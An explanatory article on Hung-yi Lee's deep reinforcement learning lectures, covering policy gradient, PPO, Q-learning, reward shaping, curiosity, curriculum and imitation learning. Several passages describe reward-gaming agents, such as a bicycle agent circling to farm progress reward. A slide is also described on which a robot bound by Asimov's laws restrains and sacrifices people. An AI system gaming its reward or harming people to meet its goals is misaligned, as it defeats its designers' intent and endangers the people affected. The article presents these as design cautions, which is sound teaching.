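# Hung-yi Lee's deep reinforcement learning lectures: reward shaping, imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning

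## What do the lectures cover, and how does an agent learn from a given reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting rewards. The program finds out how well it did, sometimes much later, but isn't told the right action at each step. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅), a professor at National Taiwan University, has taught the subject in Mandarin since at least 2017, as part of general machine learning courses whose slides and recordings he posts online.

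### The courses and who uses them

Lee's fullest treatment of deep reinforcement learning dates from June 2018. National Taiwan University (2018) lists eight recordings from three class days, and a volunteer's Chinese notes, *Book_李宏毅老師Deep Reinforcement Learning 2018課程筆記*, give their titles. The first lecture, marked as a review, covers policy gradient, and the second covers Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The next three cover Q-learning, followed by one each on actor-critic methods, sparse reward and imitation learning.

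In 2021 Lee compressed all of this into one unit of a course for beginners. In *Machine Learning (ML) 2021*, Lee (2021) told students that the course could be their first in the field, set no entry test or enrolment cap, and promised to record every lecture. An English version came out a week after the Mandarin one. Software transcribed, translated and re-voiced the lectures, and people corrected the text. The course page, National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2021 Spring* (2021), lists reinforcement learning as the twelfth of fifteen homework topics. The technical part of Lee's slides for that unit, *Introduction of Deep Reinforcement Learning (RL)*, is mostly about policy gradient and critics. PPO has one slide of explanation and two of demonstration videos, and Q-learning has one slide. For both, Lee refers students to his older recordings.

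Other people's use of the lectures gives some idea of their audience. 新智元's *强化学习从入门到放弃* (2018), a resource list from a Chinese AI news outlet, recommended Lee's course alongside those of Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Jiang based a Texas A&M University class, *Deep Reinforcement Learning (continued)*, on one of the older videos, and Wang reused the slides with credit in *Reinforcement Learning* at Louisiana State University. A volunteer archive on GitHub, *李宏毅2021春季机器学习课程课件及作业* (2021), copied the 2021 files week by week and linked to the recordings on the Chinese video site Bilibili. Datawhale, a Chinese open-source learning community, wrote its free textbook *Easy RL* largely from Lee's lectures. The book's GitHub repository had 11,214 stars (users' bookmarks) and 2,025 forks (copies) in May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' directory entry *easy-rl*. Stars are a better measure of interest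 than of reading, but few university lectures attract this much interest.

### Actor, environment and reward

An actor, which most of the literature calls a policy, is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. In Lee's running example, the arcade game Space Invaders, the actor receives the pixels on the screen and picks left, right or fire. The environment is the game itself, which returns a new screen and a reward after each action. In this example, killing an alien earns 5 points and moving sideways earns nothing. The game ends when all the aliens are dead or one of them has destroyed the player's ship. One complete game is an episode. Its sequence of observations and actions, τ = s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, is a trajectory, and training aims to maximize the sum of the trajectory's rewards, R(τ).

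Go fits the same description, but its reward is much sparser. The actor sees the board and outputs the next move. It receives 0 for nearly every move, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so its only feedback on a hundred or more decisions is a single number at the end.

Lee also uses Go to show why reinforcement learning is useful. Supervised training would require a person to label each board position with the correct next move, which the person may not know, but anyone can tell who won. Lee advises, "Don't use RL when you have labeled data." This makes sense because most of the methods that follow use extensive trial and error to recover information that a label would supply directly.

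Lee presents reinforcement learning as the same three steps he uses for all of machine learning. The first step is to write down a function with unknown parameters, in this case a network with one output per action. The network resembles an image classifier, but the program picks its action at random according to the scores (say, 0.7 for left, 0.2 for right and 0.1 for fire) instead of always taking the highest. The second step is to define a loss, which is the total reward with its sign reversed. The third step is optimisation, where Lee locates the main difficulty. Ordinary training works backwards from the loss through every component to the parameters, but the game and its scoring rule are black boxes with randomness in them, so no gradient passes through.

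### Policy gradient: how to score an action

Lee's way around the black boxes starts with a simpler problem, which is how to make an actor take, or avoid, one particular action â when it sees one particular observation s. For taking it, this is classification. Treat â as the correct label and minimise the cross-entropy e = −log p(â|s), where p(â|s) is the probability the actor gives to that action. For avoiding it, minimise −e. With many such pairs, some more important than others, each gets a weight Aₙ, and the loss becomes

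L = Σ Aₙ eₙ.

A weight of +1.5 means the actor should take the action, −0.5 means it should preferably avoid it, and −10 means it should never take it. The pairs come from recording everything the actor sees and does over many episodes. Lee presents a series of ways to choose the weights, each fixing a problem with the previous one.

Lee's version 0 sets Aₙ to the reward that came immediately after the action. In Space Invaders only firing earns points, so an actor trained this way learns to fire all the time. It never learns to dodge, or to move under an alien before shooting, because the immediate reward leaves out an action's later effects. In Go the result would be worse, because nearly every weight would be zero.

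Version 1 therefore weights each action by the cumulative reward from that moment to the end of the episode, Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_N. A move to the right then gets credit for the kill that follows. But it gets just as much credit for a kill five hundred steps later that it probably had nothing to do with. Version 2 multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a 5-point kill ten steps later adds about 1.7 to the action's weight.

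Another fault appears when every reward is positive. If a game gives at least 10 points at every step, every weight is positive, and training raises the probability of every action it sampled, including the worst. Since probabilities must sum to one, other actions become less likely just because the actor did not try them. As Lee puts it, good and bad are relative, and 10 points is a poor result in this game. Version 3 therefore subtracts a baseline b from every weight so that some become negative. As long as b does not depend on the action, subtracting it reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

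Lee's older slides reach the same method from the other end. National Taiwan University's *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which dates from 2017, starts from the expected total reward R̄ and gives its gradient as

∇R̄ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ Σₜ R(τⁿ) ∇log p(aₜⁿ|sₜⁿ),

where n counts the N episodes played. The formula shows how the method gets past the black boxes. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the actor's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain the actor's parameters, so they vanish from the gradient. Nobody needs to know how the game works. Because −log p is the cross-entropy e, going downhill on L with the whole episode's reward as the weight is the same thing as going uphill on R̄, up to a constant. The 2021 presentation gives up this derivation and gains a great deal in readability; a student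 who can train a classifier already knows most of it.

With this method, the actor has to act somewhat randomly while it collects data, since one that always moves left will never collect data on what firing does. Lee suggests rewarding higher entropy (a more even spread) in the actor's output, or adding noise to its parameters. Training is also slow because the program must discard its data and play again after each update. The recorded games show what the old actor did, and the new one might never have reached those situations.

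### The critic

A constant baseline is crude because 10 points may be poor in one situation and excellent in another. Lee's version 3.5 replaces b with V(s), the output of a second network called the critic. V(s) is the discounted reward that the actor can expect to collect after seeing s, so it depends on the actor as well as on s. The 2017 slides illustrate this with *Hikaru no Go*, a manga about a boy who learns Go. The same ambitious move has a low value while he is a beginner, because he cannot handle what comes next, and a high value once he is stronger.

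There are two ways to train a critic. The Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends and fits V(sₜ) to the observed return. The temporal-difference (TD) method uses the relation between the values of neighbouring observations, V(sₜ) = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), and adjusts the network after every step to make the two sides match. Lee uses an example from Richard Sutton's textbook to show that the two methods can give different values from the same data. A critic has seen eight episodes, with no discounting. In one, observation s_a gives reward 0, then s_b gives reward 0, and the episode ends. The other seven begin and end at s_b, six with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Both methods give V(s_b) = 3/4, because six of the eight visits to s_b earned 1. For s_a, Monte Carlo gives 0, the return of the only episode that included it, while TD gives 0 + V(s_b) = 3/4.

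Monte Carlo gives 0, because the only episode that passed through s_a received no reward. Temporal difference (TD) gives 3/4, because s_a gave a reward of 0 and led to s_b, which is worth 3/4 on average. The Monte Carlo estimate matches the record exactly. The TD estimate is the better forecast if what happens after s_b does not depend on how the game got there, but the worse one if passing through s_a reduces later rewards. According to the 2017 slides, Monte Carlo estimates are unbiased but have a large variance because they add up many random rewards, while TD estimates vary less but may be biased because they rely on another estimate. TD also does not have to wait for very long episodes to finish.

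With a critic in hand, an action's weight is Gₜ − V(sₜ): how much better things went than this actor usually manages from here. One fault is left. V(sₜ) is an average over many possible continuations, while Gₜ comes from one game that may have been lucky. Lee's version 4 averages on both sides and arrives at the advantage,

Aₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

(With discounting, V(sₜ₊₁) is multiplied by γ, which the slide leaves out.) An example on Lee's slide shows how much it helps to use averages instead of a single game. From sₜ, five sampled games return 1, −10, 2, 3 and 100, an average of 19.2. After the action, five games from sₜ₊₁ return 3, −5, 1, 4 and 101, an average of 20.8. If the action itself earned no reward, its advantage is 1.6, which makes it slightly good. With a single game from sₜ₊₁ in place of the average, its weight could have been anywhere from −24.2 to +81.8. This method is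 called advantage actor-critic, and in practice the two networks often share their first layers, since both process the same screen.

### PPO: using the same data more than once

The actor must still play new games after every update. Lee uses another scene from the manga to explain an alternative. The boy learns on-policy when he learns from his own games, and off-policy when he learns by watching a stronger player. If an actor could learn from games played by a different actor, including its own earlier self, it could use one batch of data for many updates.

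The tool for this is importance sampling, a way of estimating an average under one distribution p with samples from another distribution q:

E under p of f(x) = E under q of f(x) · p(x)/q(x).

Samples that q produces too often count for less, and those it produces too rarely count for more. *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a reader's notes on Lee's 2018 lecture, applies this idea to actors. The old actor collected the data used to train the new one, and each recorded action gets the weight ρ = p_new(a|s) / p_old(a|s). Strictly, the weight should also include how likely each actor was to reach the observation s, but that is nearly impossible to compute, so the derivation assumes the two probabilities are about equal and drops them. The objective to maximise is then the average of ρ·A, where the advantages A come from the old actor's games.

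The assumption holds, and the weights are useful, only while the two actors are similar. Course slides from the University of Waterloo show that the variance has an extra factor of p/q, so a reliable estimate takes more and more samples as the ratio moves away from 1. If the old actor took an action one time in a hundred and the new one takes it half the time, each recorded instance gets a weight of 50. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes the aim as making the largest possible improvement with the available data without taking a step so large that performance collapses. PPO has two ways of keeping the actors similar.

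One is a penalty. George Washington University's *10.2 Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* writes the objective as

E[ρ·A − β·KL(old, new)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the price of moving away. The distance is between the actions the two networks would choose, not between their parameters. In lecture slides on the algorithm, Machado adds that β should grow when the divergence gets large. Another reader's notes on Lee's slides, *Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the drawback: the KL term is complex and brings in one more setting to tune. The alternative, which Lee calls PPO2, does without it and maximises

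E[min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)].

Clip moves any ρ outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε to the nearest end of that range, and ε is usually 0.2. If an action has an advantage A of +1, training raises its probability and ρ climbs from 1. At ρ = 1.5 the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2, and the minimum stays at 1.2 if ρ goes higher, so there is no incentive to raise it further. If the advantage is −1, training lowers the probability, and the incentive disappears once ρ falls below 0.8. Using the minimum also lets training correct a bad action that has become more likely. With ρ = 1.5 and A = −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped −1.5, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

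In the CartPole example in *Proximal Policy Optimization*, where the program balances a pole on a cart, PPO makes 80 updates from each batch of 512 steps, while plain policy gradient makes one. PPO then discards the batch, which is why those notes class it as on-policy, as most of the literature does. Lee's slide, however, introduces it under off-policy learning. Each label describes part of the procedure, because the data come from a slightly older copy of the same actor.

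### Q-learning: acting through the critic alone

The three Q-learning lectures of 2018 take a different approach, and the 2017 slides from National Taiwan University already set out its main parts. The critic V(s) estimates how good a situation is but doesn't show which action to take. Q(s, a) is the reward the actor can expect if it sees s, takes action a and then continues to act as before. Choosing the action with the highest Q in every situation gives a new actor that is at least as good as the old one everywhere. The proof starts with a single step, since taking the best action once and then returning to the old behavior cannot lower the expected reward. The same argument applies to two steps, then three, and so on to the end of the game. No actor network is necessary, because Q determines the action.

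To learn Q, the program applies the temporal-difference idea again and trains Q(sₜ, aₜ) towards the target

rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a).

The same network produces both the estimate and the target, so each update also moves the target. To limit this, the program computes targets with a target network, a frozen copy of Q that it refreshes only occasionally while the original trains. The program also stores past steps (s, a, r, next s) in a large replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Old steps remain usable because each one records only how the environment responded to an action, which does not depend on which actor took it. When Q is a deep network, the method is called deep Q-network, or DQN.

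In practice Q values come out too high, and the max in the target is to blame. Suppose four actions are all worth exactly 0 but the network, being imperfect, rates them at 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. The maximum is 1. Errors in the upward direction get selected, enter the target and spread to earlier situations. Double DQN, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues developed, splits the job between two networks:

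rₜ + γ Q′(sₜ₊₁, argmaxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a)).

Q picks the action and Q′ estimates its value. If Q overrates an action, Q′ will probably give it a more sensible value, and if Q′ overrates one, that doesn't make Q more likely to pick it. The target network can serve as Q′, so the correction adds almost no work. Dueling DQN, another refinement in the slides, has the network compute Q as a value for the situation plus an advantage for each action, so what it learns about a situation carries over to actions it has not tried there.

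Continuous actions are harder to handle. With three buttons, the program can find the best action by comparing three numbers. But a steering angle or the force on a robot's joint can take infinitely many values, so the program would have to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. The 2017 slides address this with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which brings back the actor. The actor network outputs an action, the action goes into Q, and training holds Q fixed while it adjusts the actor to increase Q's output. An ordinary critic only measures how good the actor's action was, but in DDPG the gradient through Q also indicates how to change the action, such as a little more to the left or a little less force. DDPG also uses the familiar techniques of noise on the actions for exploration, a replay buffer, and slow-moving target copies of both networks.

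## What can be done when rewards are rare, and what goes wrong when they are added by hand?

Every method so far needs some actions to earn more reward than others. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, so most actions earn the same. Lee's example is a robot arm that has to bolt on a screw. An untrained arm moves at random and practically never picks up a screw, lines it up and turns it, so every reward in its records is 0. The critic fits those records by rating every situation 0. Every action's advantage is then 0 too, so training doesn't change the actor. Collecting more data barely helps. If a task requires the right choice among three actions twenty times in a row, choosing at random succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

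Lee's 2018 lecture on sparse reward covered four remedies: reward shaping, curiosity, curriculum learning and hierarchical reinforcement learning. The 2021 lecture keeps the first two. A variant of the 2021 slides still has a page on curriculum learning, but the official file does not, and neither includes hierarchical reinforcement learning.

### Play or study

In reward shaping, developers add extra rewards to guide the agent. Lee's 2018 example is a child who can play, which brings a reward of +1 now and −100 at step 100, or study, which brings −1 now and +100 at step 100. An adult can easily see that studying is better, but an agent that discounts later rewards may not find this out. The two rewards are 99 steps apart, so with a discount factor of 0.95, the later 100 points are worth 100 × 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.62.

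| Discount factor | Play | Study | Study, with +1 now instead of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.38 | −0.38 | +1.62 |
| 0.99 | −35.97 | +35.97 | +37.97 |

Playing is the better choice at a discount factor of 0.95, and studying is much better at 0.99. The two choices tie at about 0.9545, so a very small change in a setting that programmers often pick by habit can reverse the agent's preference. Lee's remedy is to leave the discount factor alone and give the child an immediate reward of +1 for studying, which makes studying the better choice even at 0.95. In the variant slides, Lee remarks that rewards in human life are also very sparse and that "We are good at reward shaping."

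Strictly, this is an example of delayed rewards rather than rare ones. WalkingLabs' *Reward Design*, an online text, separates how often a reward appears from how soon it appears. The child gets a reward at once for either choice, but that early reward encourages the wrong one. The screw-bolting arm, by contrast, gets no reward until it succeeds, and no choice of discount factor would help it.

### Shaped rewards in Doom

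Lee's main example of shaping in practice is a program that plays Doom, a 1993 shooting game. It won one track of a 2016 contest. *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018), the organisers' account, explains that the bots fought each other in a maze-like world and had to choose their actions from the screen image alone. Wu and Tian (2017), in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, describe how they trained the winner. The basic reward was +1 for a kill and −1 for dying. To these they added several smaller ones:

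| Event | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Each action, whatever it is | −0.008 |
| Each action that leaves the player almost where it was | −0.03 |
| Each unit of distance moved | +0.00009 |
| Each unit of health lost | −0.05 |
| Each unit of health picked up | +0.04 |
| Each unit of ammunition lost | −0.04 |
| Each unit of ammunition picked up | +0.15 |

These numbers determine how much each behaviour counts relative to the others. A player that stands still loses 0.038 per action, so about 26 idle actions cancel out a kill. The distance terms use the player's true coordinates from the game engine. The bot could compete in the contest without using these coordinates because the reward is needed only during training.

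The bot won 10 of the 11 rounds it played and scored 559 frags (kills minus suicides) against 413 for the runner-up. It is hard to say how much of this came from the shaped rewards, because Wu and Tian also trained the bot on a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, beginning on a simple square map with slow, weak opponents. A program shifted the bot towards harder tasks once it was scoring more than 10 frags. When they trained an ordinary actor-critic directly on the contest map against eight opponents, it never played sensibly. Hand-written rules also raised the average on the contest map from 8.66 frags to 10.34. Wu and Tian varied the curriculum, the input frames and these rules in their experiments, but never removed the shaped rewards.

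One of the added rewards clearly did not work. Picking up ammunition earned the largest bonus per unit, and more when the bot was running low, yet Wu and Tian found that their bots seldom picked it up, even when they could no longer shoot. This hurt the bots less than it might seem, because a player who dies in the game comes back with fresh ammunition.

### Which bonuses change the goal

The variant slides include a caution about shaping, "Need domain knowledge," beside a robot arm that gets a reward for moving closer to its target. Suppose the arm has to lower a ring over a peg. If it is rewarded for closeness, it can collect most of the bonus by pressing the ring against the side of the peg. To finish the job, it would have to back away and lift the ring, losing reward as it did so. Somebody who knew the task would reward the arm for getting the ring above the peg first.

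Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked in 1999 which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer, which the study notes *Reward Engineering* summarise, is known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which represents how promising the state looks. Moving from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

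The proof comes down to a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over an episode from s₀ to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy's total from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Ng and his colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form makes a wrong policy optimal in at least one environment.

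In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Their reward lacked the cancellation because it gave points for progress towards the goal but took none away for riding back. The program learned to ride in circles. If a lap takes the bicycle 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back, and each metre of progress gains 1 point, every lap adds 10 points, without limit. With a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, and no discounting, the second half of the lap loses the 10 points gained in the first.

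The Doom rewards fail the same test. A bot gets a reward of 0.15 for picking up a unit of ammunition and a penalty of 0.04 for losing it, so it could gain 0.11 per unit, before other penalties, by collecting ammunition and firing it at a wall. The bots did not do this. A bonus that could mislead a bot may do no harm in a game where other rewards are easier to get, but nobody can tell that in advance from the table of rewards.

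Potential-based shaping addresses only part of Lee's caution, because it guarantees that the best policy stays the best but not that training will find it. With minus the distance as the potential, the shaped reward still pulls the arm with the ring towards the side of the peg in the short run. Stanford University's *Reward Learning* notes that such terms can change how learning proceeds while leaving optimal policies unchanged. The designer therefore still needs to know the task well enough to choose a good Φ. Ideally, Φ would be the value of each state under the best policy, and the shaped reward r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would then have the same form as the advantage in Lee's actor-critic method. But the critic can't supply those values at the start of a sparse task, because it has seen no rewards, so the designer has to guess them.

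In the example of the child, playing is the best policy for the stated rewards at a discount factor of 0.95, ahead by about 0.75. By the theorem, no potential-based bonus could change that, because it would shift both totals equally. Lee's +1 for studying works because it is not potential-based. He wants to change what the agent prefers, since the discounted total poorly reflects what the adult wants. This kind of shaping is an attempt to correct the objective, so it is only as good as the designer's judgement. Neither version of the 2021 slides mentions potentials or the 1999 result, so students get the warning without a way to tell the two kinds of bonus apart.

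Later research has tried to reduce the guesswork. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent* adds a second agent that learns a dense reward while the first learns to act on it, a method that reportedly needs no domain knowledge. In *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues instead start the agent with only the sparse reward and give it a potential-based one later, modelled on toddlers, who wander before they pursue goals. A maze illustrates the reasoning behind a 2025 follow-up by Park, Yang and colleagues. An agent given dense rewards from the start may keep walking into a wall between it and the goal, while one given only sparse rewards may never find the goal. Starting with sparse rewards reverses the usual advice to give the most help at the beginning. It also assumes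 that early wandering will lead the agent to something useful, which is doubtful for the screw-bolting arm.

### Curiosity

With curiosity, the designer doesn't have to guess which states are promising. The agent gets extra reward for seeing something new "but meaningful", in the words of Lee's 2021 slide. Without the second condition, the agent could keep earning reward by watching unpredictable movement that has no bearing on it, such as leaves in a breeze, an example from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017).

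The simplest version of curiosity trains a network to predict the next image from the current image and the action, and rewards the agent in proportion to the prediction error. As a place becomes familiar, the error and the reward shrink, so the agent moves on. But no network can predict where each leaf on a tree will be a moment later, so the error stays high and an agent that watches the tree keeps collecting reward without learning anything useful.

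Pathak and colleagues therefore make the prediction in a different space. One network turns each image s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s). A second, the inverse model, has to work out from φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁) which action the agent took in between. Training these two together gives the features a reason to record a wall that gets nearer when the agent walks forward, and no reason to record leaves, because leaves carry no information about the action. A third network, the forward model, takes φ(sₜ) and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁). The curiosity reward is its squared error,

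rⁱₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²,

where η sets the scale. The agent then maximises the sum of this and whatever the game itself pays.

Pathak and colleagues tested the idea in a Doom maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was +1 for finding a vest. They ran each method three times. From a starting room about 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, an actor-critic with curiosity found it every time, while the ordinary actor-critic never did. An earlier exploration method, which rewards an agent for gaining information about its environment, averaged 46%. From a room about 350 steps away, the agent with curiosity succeeded in two of three runs, and a version based on curiosity about raw pixels never succeeded. When they replaced 40% of the image with white noise, a crude stand-in for the leaves, the full method still succeeded every time from the nearer room, but the pixel version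 did much worse.

Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing new scenery. It then met a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent had no experience of anything beyond the pit, so it had no incentive to cross. When an agent trained on the first level was trained further on the third, it got worse, and its average distance fell from 319 to 98. Once it could get no further, everything within reach was familiar, so the bonus shrank to almost nothing and its skills decayed. They compare this to boredom.

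Filtering out what the agent can't influence leaves another loophole. A 2019 article in 新智元 describes an agent with a television whose channels it can switch. Because the picture depends on the agent's action, features trained to predict actions may well keep it, but what the next channel shows is still unpredictable. The agent can keep switching channels and never look for its goal. The article's solution is to reward only observations that take some effort to reach from those already in memory, so a new channel earns no reward because it takes only one button press. The survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) describes other methods that replace the prediction error with the variance of several errors so that agents can explore random environments.

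### Easier starts and smaller goals

Curriculum learning can leave the reward as it is and change where training begins. The method in Lee's 2018 lecture comes from *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which starts a robot close to the goal. From there even clumsy movements sometimes succeed and earn the reward. The program then finds new starting points by taking short random walks from the existing ones, and tries the robot from each. It keeps those whose average return lies between a minimum and a maximum. Below the minimum the robot almost never succeeds and has nothing to learn from, and above the maximum it has already mastered the task. Repeating this moves the starting points outwards until they cover the positions from which the robot will eventually have to do the task.

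The idea is much older than deep learning. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) reports that researchers used it in 1996 to train a robot to shoot a ball into a goal. With the ring and the peg, the arm first practises the last centimetre of the descent. It never earns a reward for touching the side, so it avoids the problem with the closeness bonus. However, someone must supply a finished state and be able to put the robot there, which is easy in a simulator but often awkward on a factory floor.

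Hierarchical reinforcement learning breaks a long task into shorter ones. Lee explains it with a joke about a university in which the principal sets a grand aim, the professor turns it into projects, and the student does the actual work. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018), which Lee cites, each higher level acts by choosing a state for the level below to reach within a fixed number of steps. The lower level gets a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, so it can practise on a nearby goal long before the agent reaches the distant one.

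At first the lower level (the student) can't do anything the upper level (the professor) asks, so the upper level can't judge which subgoals are worthwhile. Levy and colleagues deal with this by rewriting the record. If the upper level asked for state A and the lower level ended up at B, they store the attempt as though the upper level had asked for B. The failed attempt then becomes a valid example of how to reach B. But an upper level trained only on rewritten records would never learn that some requests are impossible. In the version for continuous movement, they therefore sometimes test a subgoal without rewriting it and penalize the upper level if the lower level misses it. On a corridor of nine squares, agents with two layers of subgoals almost always succeeded after 3 episodes, while an agent without subgoals took 8.

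## How can an agent learn when no reward is given?

In the last part of his 2021 lecture, Lee covers imitation learning, also called learning from demonstration, in which the actor receives no reward. The actor can still act and see what happens, but it learns from recordings of an expert doing the task. For a self-driving car, these come from human drivers, and for a robot, from a person who moves its arm through the task by hand.

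### Why do without a reward

Lee gives two reasons, both already in his 2017 slides, *Imitation Learning*. One is that some tasks, such as driving, have no obvious reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng point out that a driver wants several things at once and can't easily write down how to trade them off. Even simple tasks can need an odd formula. To get a simulated arm to push a peg into a hole precisely enough, Finn, Levine and Abbeel used the cost wd² + v log(d² + α) in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), where d is the remaining distance and w, v and α are constants. Near the hole, d² barely changes, but the logarithmic term still lowers the cost noticeably over the last few millimetres.

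Lee's other reason is that hand-crafted rewards "can lead to uncontrolled behavior". The 2021 slides illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, it must obey orders that don't conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself when this doesn't conflict with the first two. On the slide, a robot bound by these laws concludes that it must restrain people and sacrifice some of them so that humanity survives. The slide gives no source for this scenario, but it is close to the plot of the 2004 film *I, Robot*.

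The slide illustrates how instructions that sound complete can permit something their author would never accept. The First Law conflicts with itself whenever every available choice lets somebody come to harm, and a machine that resolves the conflict by counting lives could reach the same conclusion as the machine in Lee's example. But the story is fiction and isn't evidence about trained agents. The Laws are ranked prohibitions, while a reward is a number to maximise. The First Law also plainly forbids injuring a human being, and the machine gets around this only by reading "a human being" as "humanity". The story gives no reason to think that a reward learned from people would be safer.

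In a smaller but real case, Finn and colleagues wrote a cost function by hand for a robot that had to slide a plate into a dish rack. The robot learned to do this fast and too forcefully, and it cracked one of the plates.

### Copying the expert

Demonstrations are labelled data, since each observation comes with the action the expert took. Lee advises avoiding reinforcement learning when labels exist, and the simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised training instead. In driving, for example, a network receives what the driver saw and learns to output what the driver did, such as "forward". This can work well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project from the 1980s whose network had a single hidden layer of five units. It learned to steer from camera images and drove across North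 America.

Lee finds three faults in the method. The first is that experts visit few states. A good driver stays in the lane, so the recordings contain almost nothing about what to do when the car is heading for the kerb.

The learner also copies everything, including habits irrelevant to the task. In the 2017 slides, a teacher speaks and gestures. Only the speech matters, but supervised learning penalizes errors in both equally. A network too small to learn both may therefore learn the gestures and get the speech wrong. Osa and colleagues make the same point about robots, whose recorded demonstrations contain unnecessary motions that somebody has to separate out.

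The last fault, which the 2017 slides call mismatch, makes the first one worse. In ordinary supervised learning, a wrong answer on one image has no influence on the next image. A driver's actions do determine what the driver sees next. If the clone steers slightly wrong, the next view differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so the clone is more likely to err again. Brunskill (2023), in *Imitation Learning in Large State Spaces*, gives the rough arithmetic. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε at each of T steps, and that after one error it may be lost for the rest of the episode. The expected number of errors is then at most about

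ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1),

which grows with the square of T. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, this comes to about 50 errors, whereas a classifier labelling 100 unrelated images would make one.

Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, fixes the mismatch by collecting expert labels for the situations the clone gets into. The program trains a first actor π₁ on the expert's recordings and lets it drive. The expert then labels each observation π₁ encountered with the action they would have taken. The program adds these labelled observations to the training data, trains π₂, and repeats. If π₁ drifts towards the kerb, the new data include a view of the kerb with the label "steer left".

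DAgger needs an expert who stays available throughout training and a car that a half-trained network can safely drive. Both requirements are easy to meet in a simulator with a program as the expert, but can be hard on a real road. DAgger also doesn't stop the network from copying the expert's gestures, because the new labels contain the same habits as the old ones. The 2021 lecture leaves out both the mismatch and DAgger and goes straight to a different approach.

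### Working out what the expert wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, then trains an actor on it. Lee argues for learning the reward first because a simple reward can produce complicated behaviour, so the reward may be easier to learn than the behaviour. His principle is "The teacher is always the best", meaning the learned reward function must score the expert's trajectories higher than anyone else's. The actor doesn't have to copy the expert's individual actions.

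Lee's loop starts with an untrained actor. In each round,

1. the actor plays and produces some trajectories;
2. the program changes the reward function so that the teacher's trajectories score higher than the actor's;
3. the actor trains on the new reward by reinforcement learning.

At the end, the program has both a reward function and an actor trained on it.

The 2017 slides show how step 2 works when the reward is linear, r = w·f(s, a). Here f(s, a) is a list of features, numbers that describe what happened at one step, and w is a list of weights to learn. Among Lee's examples is a car finding its way through a car park, with features such as staying on the road and switching between forward and reverse. Adding up the features over each trajectory and averaging over trajectories gives a vector φ(π) for the actor and φ(π̂) for the expert. An actor's expected reward is then just w·φ(π),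 and the update is

w ← w + φ(π̂) − φ(π).

Features that the expert shows more than the actor gain weight, and those that the actor shows more lose it.

Suppose the first feature measures staying on the road and the second measures switching direction. The expert's averages are (0.9, 0.4), an untrained actor's are (0.3, 0.8), and w starts at (0, 0). The update gives w = (0.6, −0.4), so staying on the road now raises the reward and switching direction lowers it. The expert scores 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.38, which is higher than the actor's 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.14, as required.

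The expert scores higher only until the actor trains on the new reward. The actor might learn to stay on the road and never switch direction, with features (1, 0) and a score of 0.6. It now outscores the expert, but it will have trouble parking because it never reverses. The next update adds (0.9, 0.4) − (1, 0) to w and gives w = (0.5, 0), which removes the penalty on switching. The rounds continue until the actor's features match the expert's and the update is zero.

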